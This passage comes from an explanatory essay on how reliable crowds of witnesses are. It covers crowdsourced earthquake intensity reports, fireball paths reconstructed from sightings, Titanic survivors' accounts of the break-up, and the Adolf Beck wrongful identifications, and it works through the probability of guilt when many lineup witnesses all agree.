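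Public reports are least reliable in the most violent shaking. From about intensity 8 upwards, the scale depends mainly on structural damage, which most respondents lack the engineering knowledge to grade. Hough (2025), in *On algorithmically determined versus traditional macroseismic intensity assignments*, found that the website's values can be lower than those experts assign, partly because of the ceiling near 9, and warned against treating the two as interchangeable. This affects few reports, since more than 95% of the data concern intensities below 7, but the affected reports include those from the places where people most need help.

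### Finding a fireball from directions

Earthquake reports are useful even when all the witnesses live on the same street, but locating a fireball requires witnesses in different places. People can't see how far away an unfamiliar light is, because a small light nearby can look identical to a large one far off, but they can point to where they saw it. The American Meteor Society and the International Meteor Organization use the same form, which asks witnesses where they were, in which direction they first and last saw the fireball, and how far above the horizon it was each time. Hankey and Perlerin (2014), in *IMO Fireball Reports*, describe how volunteers translated the form into more than two dozen languages, with all the reports going into one database.

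The direction in which a witness saw a fireball gives a line on the map. A second witness elsewhere gives another line, and the fireball should be above the point where the two cross. *AMS Fireball Program Stats & Trajectory Solver* (Hankey, 2013) describes a version of this method in which software finds where each pair of lines crosses, once for the start of the path and once for the end, then discards the most extreme crossings and averages the rest. A hundred witnesses yield 4,950 crossings for each end, but these contain no more information than the hundred reports.

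The error in the fireball's estimated position depends heavily on the angle between the witnesses' lines. Suppose one witness points exactly at the fireball and another, 100 km from it, points 5 degrees to one side. If the correct lines would cross at a right angle, the crossing point is off by about 9 km. If the witnesses are close together and the correct lines would cross at 10 degrees, the same mistake has a larger effect. It moves the crossing point by about 34 km if it widens the angle, and by 100 km if it narrows it.

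Reports from only a few witnesses may not be enough to locate an event. When a fireball dropped the Dingle Dell meteorite in Australia, three people reported it with a phone app that records direction from the phone's compass. According to *The Dingle Dell meteorite* (2018), these reports first alerted the research team to the fireball, but the directions were too inconsistent to fix its position.

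### How far off the paths are

Larger crowds do better, though they are still far less precise than cameras. Moser (2017), in *Comparing Eyewitness-Derived Trajectories of Bright Meteors to Instrumentally-Observed Data*, used public reports alone to recalculate the paths of 33 fireballs that NASA cameras had recorded. For fireballs with more than 75 reports, the witnesses' path was about 50 km from the cameras' path on average. The speed was within 20%, and the radiant (the point in the sky from which the fireball came) was within 15 degrees. Fireballs with fewer reports had errors nearly twice as large on every measure except the height at which the fireball ended. The number of reports may not fully explain this difference, because a fireball with more reports has probably also been seen from more directions.

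An error of 50 km is too large to come from random witness error alone. If 75 witnesses were each 150 km away and typically wrong by 30 degrees, a typical miss would be 87 km. If their errors were also independent and their lines of sight crossed at wide angles, the average would be only about 10 km off. Most of the 50 km error must therefore come from mistakes the witnesses share, lines that cross at narrow angles, or the way the software combines the reports.

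The method used to combine reports makes a large difference. *Estimating fireball luminous tracks using citizen observations* (Takala, Bruus and colleagues, 2025) tests two methods on reports of prominent fireballs over Finland. The quick method averages the crossing points, much as Hankey's did. The slower one starts with a large set of possible paths, calculates what each witness should have seen for each path, keeps the path that fits the reports best, and repeats the search around it until the fit stops improving. Compared with video, the quick method was off by 44 km on average and 73 km at worst, and the slower one by 26 km on average and 45 km at worst. Takala and colleagues call the results surprisingly good, but not good enough to justify a field search for meteorites.

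A less favourable report in eMeteorNews (2018) described attempts to match public sightings with a camera network in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as "very disappointing", because most of the sightings were inaccurate and many contradicted the cameras. This complaint is mainly about individual reports. It is compatible with the other results, because an average can be useful even when most of the reports in it are poor.

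### Which shared errors cancel

Having witnesses in different places produces better crossings and can also cancel an error that all of them share. Suppose everyone points 5 degrees too far clockwise. If all the witnesses are 150 km south of the fireball, every line passes 13 km to the east of it, and adding more witnesses from the south doesn't help. But a witness 150 km to the north who makes the same mistake produces a line that passes 13 km to the west. With witnesses all around the fireball, the errors offset one another and the average lands close to the right spot.

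Hankey encountered this problem when reconstructing the path of the fireball that dropped meteorites at Sutter's Mill in California. More than 100 people reported it, but a large share of them were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and most of those gave directions slightly too far south, which skewed the average. When Hankey used only witnesses who rated their own observing experience at 2 or higher, the path came within 2 km of the published one. Hankey acknowledged that it is hard to know which witnesses to keep before a path has been published. An investigator who tries several filters and keeps the one that gives the right result hasn't shown that it will work for other fireballs.

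Errors in height don't cancel like this. If witnesses tend to place a fireball too far above the horizon, their reports raise its estimated height whether they stood north or south of it. This fits Moser's results, in which heights calculated from witness reports ["trend high and are often unrealistic"]() and end height was the only measure that didn't improve much with more reports.

Hankey (2026) notes in *Has Something Changed in the Near-Earth Meteoroid Environment?* that the society's software assumes every fireball starts at a height of 80 km instead of using witnesses' estimates.

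Witnesses can reduce the error by measuring the angle instead of guessing it. The Geophysical Institute's *Deceptive Sky* suggests holding out a fist with the thumb up and resting it on the horizon. The tip of the thumb is then about 20 degrees above the horizon.

### Measuring a shared error and subtracting it

A bias that survives averaging (the b² in the error formula) is harmless if someone knows how large it is. Suppose cameras and crowds have both measured the height at which five earlier fireballs went out:

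| Earlier fireball | Witnesses' average | Cameras | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 km | 30 km | 12 km |
| B | 55 km | 37 km | 18 km |
| C | 34 km | 25 km | 9 km |
| D | 49 km | 28 km | 21 km |
| E | 46 km | 31 km | 15 km |

A sixth fireball then appears where there are no cameras, and 200 witnesses estimate its height. Their estimates average 47 km, with a standard deviation of 20 km. Judging by that scatter alone, the average would seem accurate to about 1.4 km, or to less than half a kilometre with 2,000 witnesses. But crowds have overestimated the height by 15 km on average, so the best estimate is 32 km.

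The corrected figure is uncertain by about 5 km, because the excess varied from one fireball to the next. More witnesses to the sixth fireball wouldn't reduce that uncertainty much. Data from more earlier fireballs would give a better estimate of the average excess, but wouldn't show how far the sixth group of witnesses differed from that average. Calibration removes only the part of a shared error that stays the same from event to event.

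Seismologists already make corrections of this kind. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre has an app whose users choose the cartoon that best matches what they felt. Quitoriano and Wald note that researchers have published a correction that aligns those choices with the USGS values. Such corrections require similar events with known answers, which nobody has for sightings of objects that remain unidentified.

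### People who felt or saw nothing

Both systems depend on volunteers, and people who noticed nothing have little reason to visit the website. Fewer than 3% of responses to "Did You Feel It?" come from people who felt no shaking. Their absence can badly distort the result when shaking is weak. Suppose twenty people in an area felt a slight tremor and their answers give a weighted sum of 10, for an intensity of 3.4. If twenty neighbours who felt nothing had also replied, and scored zero on every question, the sum would have been 5 and the formula would have given 1.1, which the system would raise to its minimum of 2. The shortage of such replies probably also explains why intensities come out too high in areas with only one or two responses.

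The USGS deals with this partly by asking for "not felt" reports and partly by asking people who felt the earthquake whether others around them felt it too. If only some did, the respondent's "yes" counts as a third or two-thirds instead of 1. One witness can therefore report on several people who will never fill in the form. Italy's national institute for geophysics goes further by letting people register in advance and contacting them after an earthquake in their area, whether or not they noticed it. Its questionnaire has gathered more than 1.5 million replies, according to *HSIT system* (Tosi, De Rubeis and Sbarra, 2024).

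A lack of reports can also be evidence. If a town of 50,000 sends none while similar towns nearby send hundreds, the shaking there was probably weak. Eos' *Overlooked data source improves quake intensity maps* describes a study that applied this reasoning to "Did You Feel It?". The inference requires knowing how readily people would have reported a stronger earthquake, and that varies a lot. Knodel and colleagues compared 151 countries and found that response rates depended on language and broadband access as well as on shaking. Publicity also affects response rates. After a 2021 earthquake near Chiba, Japan, one resident's tweet was largely responsible for bringing more than 17,000 people in the region to the American form.

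Missing witnesses distort the estimated location of a fireball less than they distort estimates of earthquake shaking. Someone who was indoors adds no line to the map, but their absence doesn't move the other witnesses' lines. Selection biases an estimate when the people who report differ from those who don't in what the investigator wants to measure. People who felt stronger shaking are more likely to report an earthquake, but there is no obvious reason why people who misjudge a fireball's direction to the left would be more likely to report it than those who misjudge it to the right.

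It is harder to tell from public reports whether large fireballs have become more frequent. In the first three months of 2026, the American Meteor Society logged 40 fireballs with at least 50 reports each, about twice the usual number, and one over western Europe drew 3,229 reports. Hankey argues that more large objects arrived, but can't rule out that AI assistants now send more witnesses to the society's form. Hankey also cites the high proportion of these fireballs with reports of sonic booms, but this support is weaker than it seems because a larger group of witnesses is more likely to include someone who heard a boom. The meteorites that people found in Germany, Ohio and Texas that March are better evidence, but they show only that those particular fireballs were large.

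## The Titanic: survivors who were right about the break-up

Survivors who said the *Titanic* had broken in two waited 73 years for confirmation. The British liner hit an iceberg in the North Atlantic late on 14 April 1912 and sank at about 2:20 the next morning, killing around 1,500 people. A United States Senate subcommittee began questioning survivors in New York on 19 April, and a British inquiry under the judge Lord Mersey opened in London on 2 May. Witnesses at both described the ship breaking apart before it went under, but both inquiries concluded that it had sunk intact, and most people believed this until 1985.

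That September, an expedition under Robert Ballard and Jean-Louis Michel found the wreck. Their photographs showed the bow and stern 1,970 feet (600 metres) apart, facing opposite directions, according to The Past's *Titanic*. A ship that broke on its way to the bottom might also have ended up in two pieces, but Mengot and Woytowich (2009) say in *The Break-up of Titanic* that the discovery confirmed a break near the surface, where people in the lifeboats could have seen it.

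### Fourteen against four

Researchers have since used the inquiry transcripts to study memory. Encyclopedia Titanica's *Survivor Accounts* lists an archival study by Riniolo, Koledin and colleagues, published in the *Journal of General Psychology* in 2003, which examines the accuracy of survivors' testimony about the final moments. *The Facts* (Wormstedt, 2003) sets out what each survivor told the two inquiries about the sinking. Of 92 witnesses, 14 said the ship broke, 4 said it didn't, and 74 didn't say or didn't know. The 14 who were right made up 78% of those who took a position, but only 15% of all the witnesses.

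The fourteen were five seamen, two quartermasters, a lookout, two stewards, two greasers (who oiled the engines) and two first-class passengers. They had left in eleven boats. The four who disagreed were Second Officer Charles Lightoller, Third Officer Herbert Pitman, first-class passenger Hugh Woolner and coal trimmer Thomas Dillon.

Seaman Edward Buley, about 200 yards away, gave one of the clearest accounts. He said the ship "snapped in two", the bow went down, and the stern settled back until it was level, floated for about five minutes, then tipped up and sank. Ten of the fourteen described the stern levelling out, which is better evidence of a break than the disappearance of the bow. When seaman John Poingdestre said that the front of the ship had vanished, a questioner pointed out that it would also have vanished if the ship had sunk head first in one piece. Poingdestre replied that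 the ship had looked short, and that the stern had righted itself after the front was gone.

Distance doesn't explain the disagreement. Woolner, who thought the ship sank whole, estimated that his boat was 150 yards away. Quartermaster Arthur Bright, in the same boat, guessed 50 to 100 yards and said the ship broke. Pitman claimed to have watched from barely 100 yards. In Pitman's boat, quartermaster Alfred Olliver thought the ship had broken but hadn't seen it plainly. Steward Henry Etches, also in that boat, thought they were a quarter of a mile away and said the ship had seemed to level itself before the last plunge.

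### Who raised the subject

The score of fourteen to four is less one-sided than it looks, because most of the fourteen brought up the break themselves. Sorting Wormstedt's extracts by whether a questioner had already mentioned a break gives a different picture:

| | Said the ship broke | Said it didn't | Unsure or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness raised it first | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Questioner raised it first | 3 | 4 | 6 |

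A witness who saw the ship break in half would probably mention it, but one who saw it sink in one piece would have no reason to add that it didn't break. Volunteered statements are therefore biased towards a break, whether or not the ship broke. The second row is biased the other way, because questioners had no need to ask people who had already described a break.

A fair count would have required asking everyone who saw the end the same question. Wormstedt complains that neither inquiry tried very hard to do this, and that the British questioners often established that a witness had seen the ship sink, then abruptly changed the subject. Most of the 74 can't be counted for either side because some were rowing with their backs to the ship, some were too far away, and many were never asked.

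Newspapers offer a larger but worse sample. In Encyclopedia Titanica's *The Titanic Break Up*, Michael Poirier gathers 101 survivors' accounts of a break. He chose them because they describe one, so they can't show what proportion of survivors saw it. Reporters also merged people's stories. Dillon and a Canadian passenger, Major Arthur Peuchen, both told reporters that the ship broke, then gave the inquiries a different account. Either they changed their minds or the reporters embellished what they said.

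### Why the officers prevailed

Lightoller, the senior surviving officer, told the British inquiry that the ship "did not and could not have broken in two". He also denied that the stern had settled back, as did Pitman and Fifth Officer Harold Lowe. One questioner raised the matter with Pitman by saying "you were an officer, perhaps you can tell us". Mersey had heard "over and over again" about the stern righting itself, but had difficulty seeing how it could have happened.

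Officers know how a ship is laid out and are used to keeping watch at night, so it is sensible to give their word more weight than a steward's. But their knowledge of ships was also a problem here. "Could not have broken" is an opinion about the strength of a hull, and Lightoller can't have learned it by looking. Pitman similarly reasoned that a stern that broke off would have stayed afloat. Suppose a judge already doubts that a liner can break in half, and an officer testifies that this one didn't, partly because he shares that doubt. If the judge treats the testimony as fresh evidence, the judge counts one belief about engineering twice.

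Some of the officers' evidence was observation rather than inference. Lightoller claimed to have watched keenly the whole time, and Lowe, about 150 yards away, was sure that a levelling stern would have been visible. Darkness weakens these claims, because the lights failed around the time of the break and after that people saw at most a black outline against the stars. Buley and another seaman, Frank Evans, insisted that the outline was clear enough, while steward C. E. Andrews said everything went black. Poor visibility casts doubt on both sides, but it is easier to miss a movement in the dark than to see a long, specific sequence of events that never happened.

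Wormstedt also suspects that the officers worried about their careers with the White Star Line, which owned the ship. That is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it. Twelve of the fourteen who described a break were also crew members, although officers perhaps had more to lose.

### Looking for a common cue

An inquiry could reasonably have worried that the fourteen had got the story from one another. Survivors spent days together on the *Carpathia*, the ship that rescued them, and Titanic Piano's *Titanic, 9/11 and the Science of Memory* (2012) identifies their conversations there as a possible source of memory conformity. By the time Lightoller testified in London, "reports of the ship breaking in two" were familiar enough that he brought them up himself. Buley and Evans, who shared a lifeboat, both put the distance at 200 yards and said the stern stayed afloat for four or five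 minutes. Their accounts may match because they had the same view or because they had talked.

The other accounts don't look like copies of one story. Witnesses put the break in different places and disagreed about how long the stern floated. Thomas Ranger and Frederick Scott were both greasers and ended up in the same lifeboat, but Ranger said the stern tipped up again before sinking and Scott said it simply sank. These differences make a single source less likely, but they don't prove the accounts were independent, because a rumour can acquire different details as people repeat it.

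The denials may also have had common sources. Colonel Archibald Gracie, a passenger who later argued in print that the ship hadn't broken, spent the night on the same upturned boat as Lightoller. Gracie's account, Observatory's *Struggling in the Water for Life*, shows that the two compared experiences. It also shows that Gracie was badly placed to judge, because he was under water and then swimming for his life. Another passenger, Lawrence Beesley, wrote a short account on the *Carpathia* that ran in American, English and colonial newspapers, according to his book (Project Gutenberg edition). In the book, Beesley denies that the ship broke. If he also denied it in the newspaper version, the most widely read survivor's story was leading people to the wrong answer.

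The lights went out, the bow vanished and there were loud noises. These could have made someone watching an intact ship sink think it had broken, but they don't explain why the stern would seem to come back level.

### How to weigh the testimony in 1912

The two sides are therefore best compared on whether the stern levelled. Dillon and Etches described the levelling without saying that the ship broke. Adding them to the ten already mentioned gives twelve witnesses for it, from eight boats. Lightoller, Pitman and Lowe denied it. In the study of the filmed quarrel, the researchers estimated witnesses' competence from their agreement. The Titanic witnesses did not all answer enough of the same questions for that, but invented figures can show what the verdict depends on.

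Suppose an ordinary witness had a 50% chance of reporting the levelling if it happened and a 5% chance if it didn't. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 50/5, or 10, and each denial has a ratio of 50/95, or about 0.53. Suppose also that officers were much more observant, with a 90% chance of reporting the levelling if it happened and the same 5% chance if it didn't. An officer's denial has a ratio of 10/95, or about 0.11, which makes it nearly as strong as evidence against the levelling as an ordinary witness's report is for it. The table starts from even odds and treats the three officers as independent, an assumption that favours their account.

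| Independent reports of levelling | If officers were ordinary observers | If officers were much better observers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 to 1 for | 9 to 1 against |
| 3 | 150 to 1 for | about even |
| 4 | 1,500 to 1 for | 12 to 1 for |

So rank could reasonably outweigh numbers if talk among the survivors had made their twelve reports worth only two independent ones, but not if they were still worth four. Someone who initially gave a break only one chance in ten would need five independent reports to reach odds of 13 to 1 in favour, with the better observers testifying against it. The twelve witnesses came from eight boats and disagreed about much else, so their reports were probably worth that many.

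Anyone who weighed the testimony carefully in 1912 should have thought a break more likely than not. The main way to avoid that conclusion was to suppose that nearly all the witnesses had heard a rumour, in which case their number would have counted for little. The inquiries could have tested that idea by asking each witness whom they had talked to and what they had read, and by asking shipbuilders to calculate whether the hull could bear the weight of a raised stern.

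### What the survivors got wrong

The same witnesses would have been a poor guide to how the ship broke. Poingdestre put the break at the foremost funnel, Bright near the middle, Evans between the third and fourth funnels, and Scott behind the fourth. Wormstedt notes that several accounts place it around the third and fourth funnels, but the reported locations span much of the ship. Estimates of how long the stern floated range from a few seconds (Bright) to two or three minutes (the lookout George Symons) to about five minutes (Buley).

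Some witnesses also described the ship as far too steep when it broke. Steward George Crowe said it "almost stood up perpendicular" and then broke. *Titanic broke in half as she sank* (Maltin, 2019) cites forensic studies that put the angle at the start of the break at about 15 degrees. In Scientific American's *How did Titanic really break up?*, the engineer Richard Woytowich puts it at about 17. Maltin also cites the *Titanic* expert Sam Halpern, who compares the raised stern to a baseball bat held out at arm's length, which is hardest to hold when horizontal. For a given length of unsupported hull, the bending force is proportional to the cosine of the angle. At 15 degrees it is 97% of its maximum, at 45 degrees 71%, and at 75 degrees, the angle Lowe gave for the final plunge, only 26%. A ship that was going to break would therefore probably do so well before it reached the steep angles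 at which a break looks most likely. Witnesses may have confused the angle at the break with the much steeper angle of the stern a few minutes later.

Experts have had trouble with the details too. James Cameron's 1997 film shows the hull tearing from the top down at about 45 degrees. According to *Marine forensics expert Richard Woytowich seeks to vindicate Titanic survivors' account* (2012), no survivor described a split from the top down. Woytowich and Roy Mengot argue that the ship failed first at the bottom. The forensic committee that supported their work had once been a leading advocate of a break starting higher up, according to Scientific American. Woytowich and Mengot checked their reconstruction against the survivors' testimony as well as the wreck, so its agreement with the testimony is not an independent test of what people saw.

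### A famous vindication

Eva Hart was seven when the Titanic sank. In an interview quoted by Biography, she recalled 70 years of arguments with people who didn't believe that the ship had broken in half. Ballard's discovery of the wreck proved her right. Had he found the hull in one piece, people might now cite the same fourteen witnesses as an example of how darkness and rumour can mislead a crowd. Like Galton's ox, the case is famous because the crowd was right, so it can't show how often survivors are right.

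A study of a later shipwreck is less exposed to this problem. *The sinking of M/V Estonia* (Öhman, Roos Af Hjelmsäter and Granhag, 2016) analysed police reports from 131 survivors of a passenger ferry that sank in the Baltic in 1994. Most of the reports were accurate on the points the researchers could check. Those points may have been easier to get right than the rest, but the result counts against the idea that terror makes survivors' testimony worthless.

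## Adolf Beck: many witnesses who identified the wrong man

Adolf Beck was a Norwegian businessman in London. English juries convicted him twice, in 1896 and 1904, of frauds that another man had committed. The evidence came mainly from the victims, who were good witnesses by ordinary standards. Most had spent an hour or so with the swindler in their own homes, so they had a far better view of him than anyone had of the *Titanic*'s last minutes. Nearly all who testified were certain that Beck was the swindler.

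### Two convictions

Cathcart's *The strange case of Adolf Beck* describes the swindler's routine. He would stop a woman in the street, pretend to have met her before, and call at her home the next day. There he introduced himself as Lord Wilton or Lord Willoughby and offered to make her his housekeeper. He wrote out a list of clothes for her to buy, gave her a worthless cheque to pay for them, and left with some of her rings, supposedly to have new ones made in the right size.

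On 16 December 1895, Ottilie Meissonier, one of the victims, came across Beck outside his flat in Victoria Street and accused him of robbing her. Police put him in an identity parade (a lineup) with seven men taken off the street. Another victim and Meissonier's servant both picked him out. After newspapers reported the arrest, more women came forward, and many of them picked him out too. Ten victims testified against him in March 1896. The judge, Sir Forrest Fulton, called the evidence of identity "absolutely overwhelming" and sentenced him to seven years.

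Beck's lawyers had a good argument that the jury never heard. In 1877 a man calling himself John Smith had gone to prison for frauds that matched the new ones in almost every detail, and the prosecution's handwriting expert thought that one person had written the notes in both sets of cases. Beck had witnesses who could place him in South America at the time of the earlier frauds. If they were right and the same man had committed both sets, Beck was innocent. Fulton refused to let the defence raise the 1877 case, ruling that it was a separate issue and would mislead the jury. Two years later an official found in Smith's prison file that Smith was circumcised, which Beck was not. The Home Office gave Beck a new prison number without the letter that marked a repeat offender, but kept him in prison until 1901.

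In 1904 the frauds began again. A detective connected the first complaint, from Pauline Scott, to Beck. She reportedly failed to recognize him when the police first took her to see him at a restaurant. The detective then had her wait near Beck's lodgings, where she accused him in the street. More women then picked him out, and a jury convicted him in June. On 7 July, while Beck was in a cell awaiting sentence, a man tried to pawn rings he had just taken from two sisters. He was John Smith, whose real name was probably Meyer, and he confessed. Beck received a pardon and £5,000.

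A committee of inquiry under a senior judge, Sir Richard Henn Collins, put most of the blame on Fulton's ruling. The Spectator (1904) reported that the committee also found disorder in the prison records and condemned the Home Office's handling of the case in 1898. *Convicting The Innocent and State Indemnity For Errors Of Criminal Justice* (Borchard and Sherrer, 2013), a reissue of Edwin Borchard's writings on wrongful convictions, quotes the committee's conclusion about the first trial: "His case was never tried." Parliament created a Court of Criminal Appeal soon afterwards.

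### Fifteen women, or twenty-two

Accounts of the case disagree about how many women made the mistake. Borchard counted ten at the first trial. The historian Rosalind Crone, in *19th century court case with all the hallmarks in today's Post Office*, also counts ten, and adds five in 1904. Postcard History's *The Mistaken Mr. Beck* (2024) reprints a statement from July 1904 that also gives a total of fifteen. Cathcart counts at least 16 people who swore in court that Beck was the swindler, but that probably includes people who had seen the swindler without losing anything to him.

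A news article from Victoria University of Wellington gives a higher number, reporting that 22 women viewed Beck before the first trial and all of them identified him. This seems to be a misunderstanding. The Spectator (1953), drawing on H. B. Irving's account of the case, reported that ten of the 22 women definitely identified Beck, one said he was not the man, and the others were uncertain. Smith also writes in *The Amazing Mr Beck* that some women didn't pick him out, and that the police ignored them.

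So fifteen is the best count of the victims who wrongly identified Beck, but other victims also looked at him. The magazine's 1904 commentary says that the women swore to his guilt ["with perfect unanimity"](). They were unanimous in court because the prosecution had called only those who identified him.

### Why separate victims made the same mistake

The women had met the swindler on different days in different places, and there is no sign that they had invented a story together. The frauds were so alike that nobody doubted one man was responsible, but the women made the same mistake about his face and identified him as Beck.

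One source of the error was how Beck became a suspect. The police suspected him only because one victim, Meissonier, saw him in the street and thought he was the swindler. Suppose London had 20 innocent men whom the victims would identify as readily as the real culprit. If Meissonier was equally likely to run into any of these 21 men, the chance that she had found the right one was 1 in 21, or about 5%. If ten more women then identified him, the chance would still be 1 in 21, because they would have identified any of the others just as readily. Their identifications show only that Beck looked like the swindler, which was already the reason for his arrest.

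It isn't clear how close the resemblance was. The 1904 statement calls it "considerable", but a medical textbook quoted in The Press' *Adolf Beck's Case* (1906) calls it "quite superficial", and Cathcart thinks photographs show two men of similar age and height who didn't look much alike. If Cathcart is right, the identity parades must have contributed a lot to the mistaken identifications.

A lineup tests memory only if the fillers, the people known to be innocent, also fit the witness's description. The men in Beck's lineup were gathered from the street and would have fit it only by luck. By some accounts, Beck was the only one with grey hair and a moustache. One victim, Juliette Kluth, picked him from among 18 men, but if only one of the 18 looked like an ageing gentleman with a moustache, the other 17 did not make the test any harder.

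Many of the women also had reason to expect the culprit to be there. According to Smith, some had read about the arrest before they went to the police. That expectation encourages a witness to choose whoever looks most like the man she remembers, without considering that he may be absent. The textbook also cites anger, since the women wanted someone punished. Certainty could also grow. In Smith's account, one victim, Daisy Grant, believed on the night of the arrest that Beck was the swindler but wanted to see him without his hat to be sure. In Cathcart's version, she says simply, "He is the man."

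Many witnesses may identify the wrong man even without a strong resemblance. Borchard describes an American case in which seventeen witnesses wrongly identified a man named Andrews as the person behind a series of bad cheques. The resemblance between Andrews and the real offender was "most remote, if not indeed nonexistent".

### When more identifications make guilt less likely

A jury can rarely tell whether a lineup was fair, but it can allow for the chance that it wasn't. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated that a jury that does this should become less sure of guilt with each agreeing witness beyond a certain number.

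Gunn and colleagues took their figures for a fair lineup from a 1994 experiment in which volunteers saw a staged crime and then tried to pick the culprit from six people. When the culprit was present, 52% of the witnesses picked him, and when he was absent, 80% still picked somebody. If those mistaken choices are spread evenly over the six people, each witness has a 13.3% chance (80/6) of picking an innocent suspect. Gunn and colleagues also assumed that one lineup in a hundred is badly biased, for instance because the suspect stands out or an officer steers the witnesses, and that each witness in a biased lineup picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

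Now suppose that half of all suspects are guilty and that n witnesses all pick the suspect. The witnesses choose independently, except that they all face the same lineup. The probability of that result together with guilt is proportional to

G = 0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

and together with innocence to

I = 0.99 × 0.133ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

The probability of guilt is G/(G + I). With three witnesses, G is 0.1465 and I is 0.0096, which gives 94%. The table compares the results with those for a lineup that is certain to be fair.

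| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Guilty, if the lineup is certainly fair | Guilty, if 1% of lineups are biased | Chance that this lineup was biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 3% |
| 2 | 94% | 91% | 5% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 59% | 83% |
| 20 | practically certain | 50% | 99.9% |

The probability of guilt peaks at three witnesses, at less than 95%. With twenty witnesses, it falls back to 50%, the same as before anyone looked at the lineup.

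Suppose 200,000 suspects, half of them guilty, are each viewed by ten witnesses, and 1% of the lineups are biased. In the fair lineups, all ten witnesses pick only about 143 of the 99,000 guilty suspects, because a witness with an ordinary memory misses the culprit nearly half the time. All ten pick practically none of the 99,000 innocent suspects. In the biased lineups, all ten pick about 349 of the 1,000 guilty suspects and about 349 of the 1,000 innocent ones. Of the 841 unanimous results, 492, or 59%, involve a guilty suspect. Most of the 841 come from biased lineups, even though those lineups are rare.

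In this model, a little disagreement therefore makes guilt more likely. If eight of the ten witnesses pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is 97%, compared with 59% when all ten do. Two dissenters are expected in a fair lineup but unlikely in one where 90% of witnesses pick the suspect.

Even if only one lineup in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues suspect that their 1% figure is too low, because a 1976 British government report on identification evidence noted that mistaken witnesses tend to settle on the same person.

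### Trying other assumptions

The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the paper in a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*. He found the mathematics interesting but objected that the paper contained no data on police lineups. He was disturbed by how readily people applied the paper to real lineups, and suspected that its conclusion depended heavily on an assumption of independence.

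The complaint about data is mostly fair. The 52% and the 13.3% come from an experiment, but the 1% and the 90% are guesses, and the paper doesn't compare lineups with ten agreeing witnesses to lineups with three. One reader who replied to Gelman doubted that real cases ever have enough witnesses for the effect to matter. That objection is less convincing, because at a 1% rate of bias the decline begins with the fourth witness.

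Gelman's suspicion about independence matters more. In the model, every witness has the same 52% chance of picking a guilty suspect from a fair lineup. But culprits differ in how memorable their faces are and how well witnesses could see them. Suppose that half of guilty suspects are easy to recognize, with a 90% chance per witness, and half are hard, with a 14% chance. The average is still 52%, but ten out of ten witnesses now commonly pick a guilty suspect from a fair lineup, so that result no longer points to bias. The probability of guilt after ten agreeing witnesses is 98%, and it doesn't fall as more witnesses agree.

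The model also treats bias as all or nothing, as Gunn and colleagues acknowledge. A real lineup might bias witnesses only slightly towards the suspect. A biased lineup might also still be informative, because witnesses' memories would add to the effect of the bias when the suspect is guilty. The next table keeps the 1% rate of bias and changes one assumption at a time.

| Unanimous witnesses | Original model | Milder bias: 60% pick the suspect either way | Bias leaves some power: 95% pick a guilty suspect, 85% an innocent one | Original bias, but some culprits are easier to recognize |
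|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| 5 | 88% | 98% | 91% | 98% |
| 10 | 59% | 96% | 79% | 98% |
| 20 | 50% | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| 30 | 50% | 70% | 97% | 98% |

With milder bias, the probability of guilt starts to fall later and falls much more slowly. It doesn't fall at all if bias makes witnesses pick an innocent suspect no more often than they would pick a guilty one in a fair lineup. If witnesses in a biased lineup are still somewhat more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, the probability falls while their agreement is mainly evidence of bias, then rises again as the weak evidence of guilt from each identification accumulates.

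The paradox therefore depends on how the lineup was run, and nobody should tell a jury that ten witnesses are worse than three without knowing a good deal about that. In every column, though, the first three or four witnesses provide most of the evidence that a larger group can. Ten agreeing witnesses to a lineup that is certainly fair would give odds of about 800,000 to 1 in favour of guilt, but with a 1% chance of bias, the best figure for ten witnesses is 98%, or about 50 to 1.

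Gunn and colleagues also found a precedent in the Talmud, which says that a defendant was acquitted if the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, found him guilty unanimously. Capital cases had 23 judges, and they interpreted the rule as an early recognition that perfect agreement suggests something has gone wrong. Another of Gelman's readers disputed this, writing that the saying is generally taken to mean that a court must stay open to new evidence. The passage in the paper at least partly supports that reader. It explains that sentence had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, and a court that has already agreed on guilt has nobody left to look for them. In any case, the judges heard the same evidence and talked to one another, so they were not much like separate witnesses at a lineup.

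### The women who did not pick Beck

A witness who picks a filler from a lineup, or picks nobody, also provides evidence. In 2008 the psychologists Steven Clark and Gary Wells calculated how different combinations of witness responses change the probability that the suspect is guilty. Identifications of the suspect raised it, and failures to identify anyone lowered it. Filler choices usually lowered it too, but not reliably when the lineup was biased. Clark and Wells urged police to record every witness's response, not only identifications of the suspect.

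The rates in Gunn's model give a rough estimate of how much a witness's failure to identify the suspect lowers the odds of guilt. In a fair lineup, each identification of the suspect multiplies the odds by 52/13.3, or 3.9, while each failure to identify him multiplies them by 48/86.7, or 0.55. A little over two failures therefore cancel one identification.

For Beck, this calculation uses Irving's figures and counts the eleven uncertain women, and the one who said no, as failures to identify him. Starting from even odds, the ten identifications alone give odds of 800,000 to 1 for guilt. Including the other twelve women lowers the odds to about 700 to 1, which still strongly favours guilt even though Beck was innocent.

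Allowing for Gunn's kind of bias barely changes this figure. If each woman had been 90% likely to pick Beck regardless, about 20 of the 22 would have done so, and only ten did. Pure chance is not a good explanation either. At the 13.3% rate for innocent suspects in a fair lineup, ten or more identifications out of 22 would happen about once in 4,000 cases. (Crone puts the number of women defrauded at around 50. If they had all viewed Beck, ten mistaken identifications would be much less surprising, with a chance of about one in eight.)

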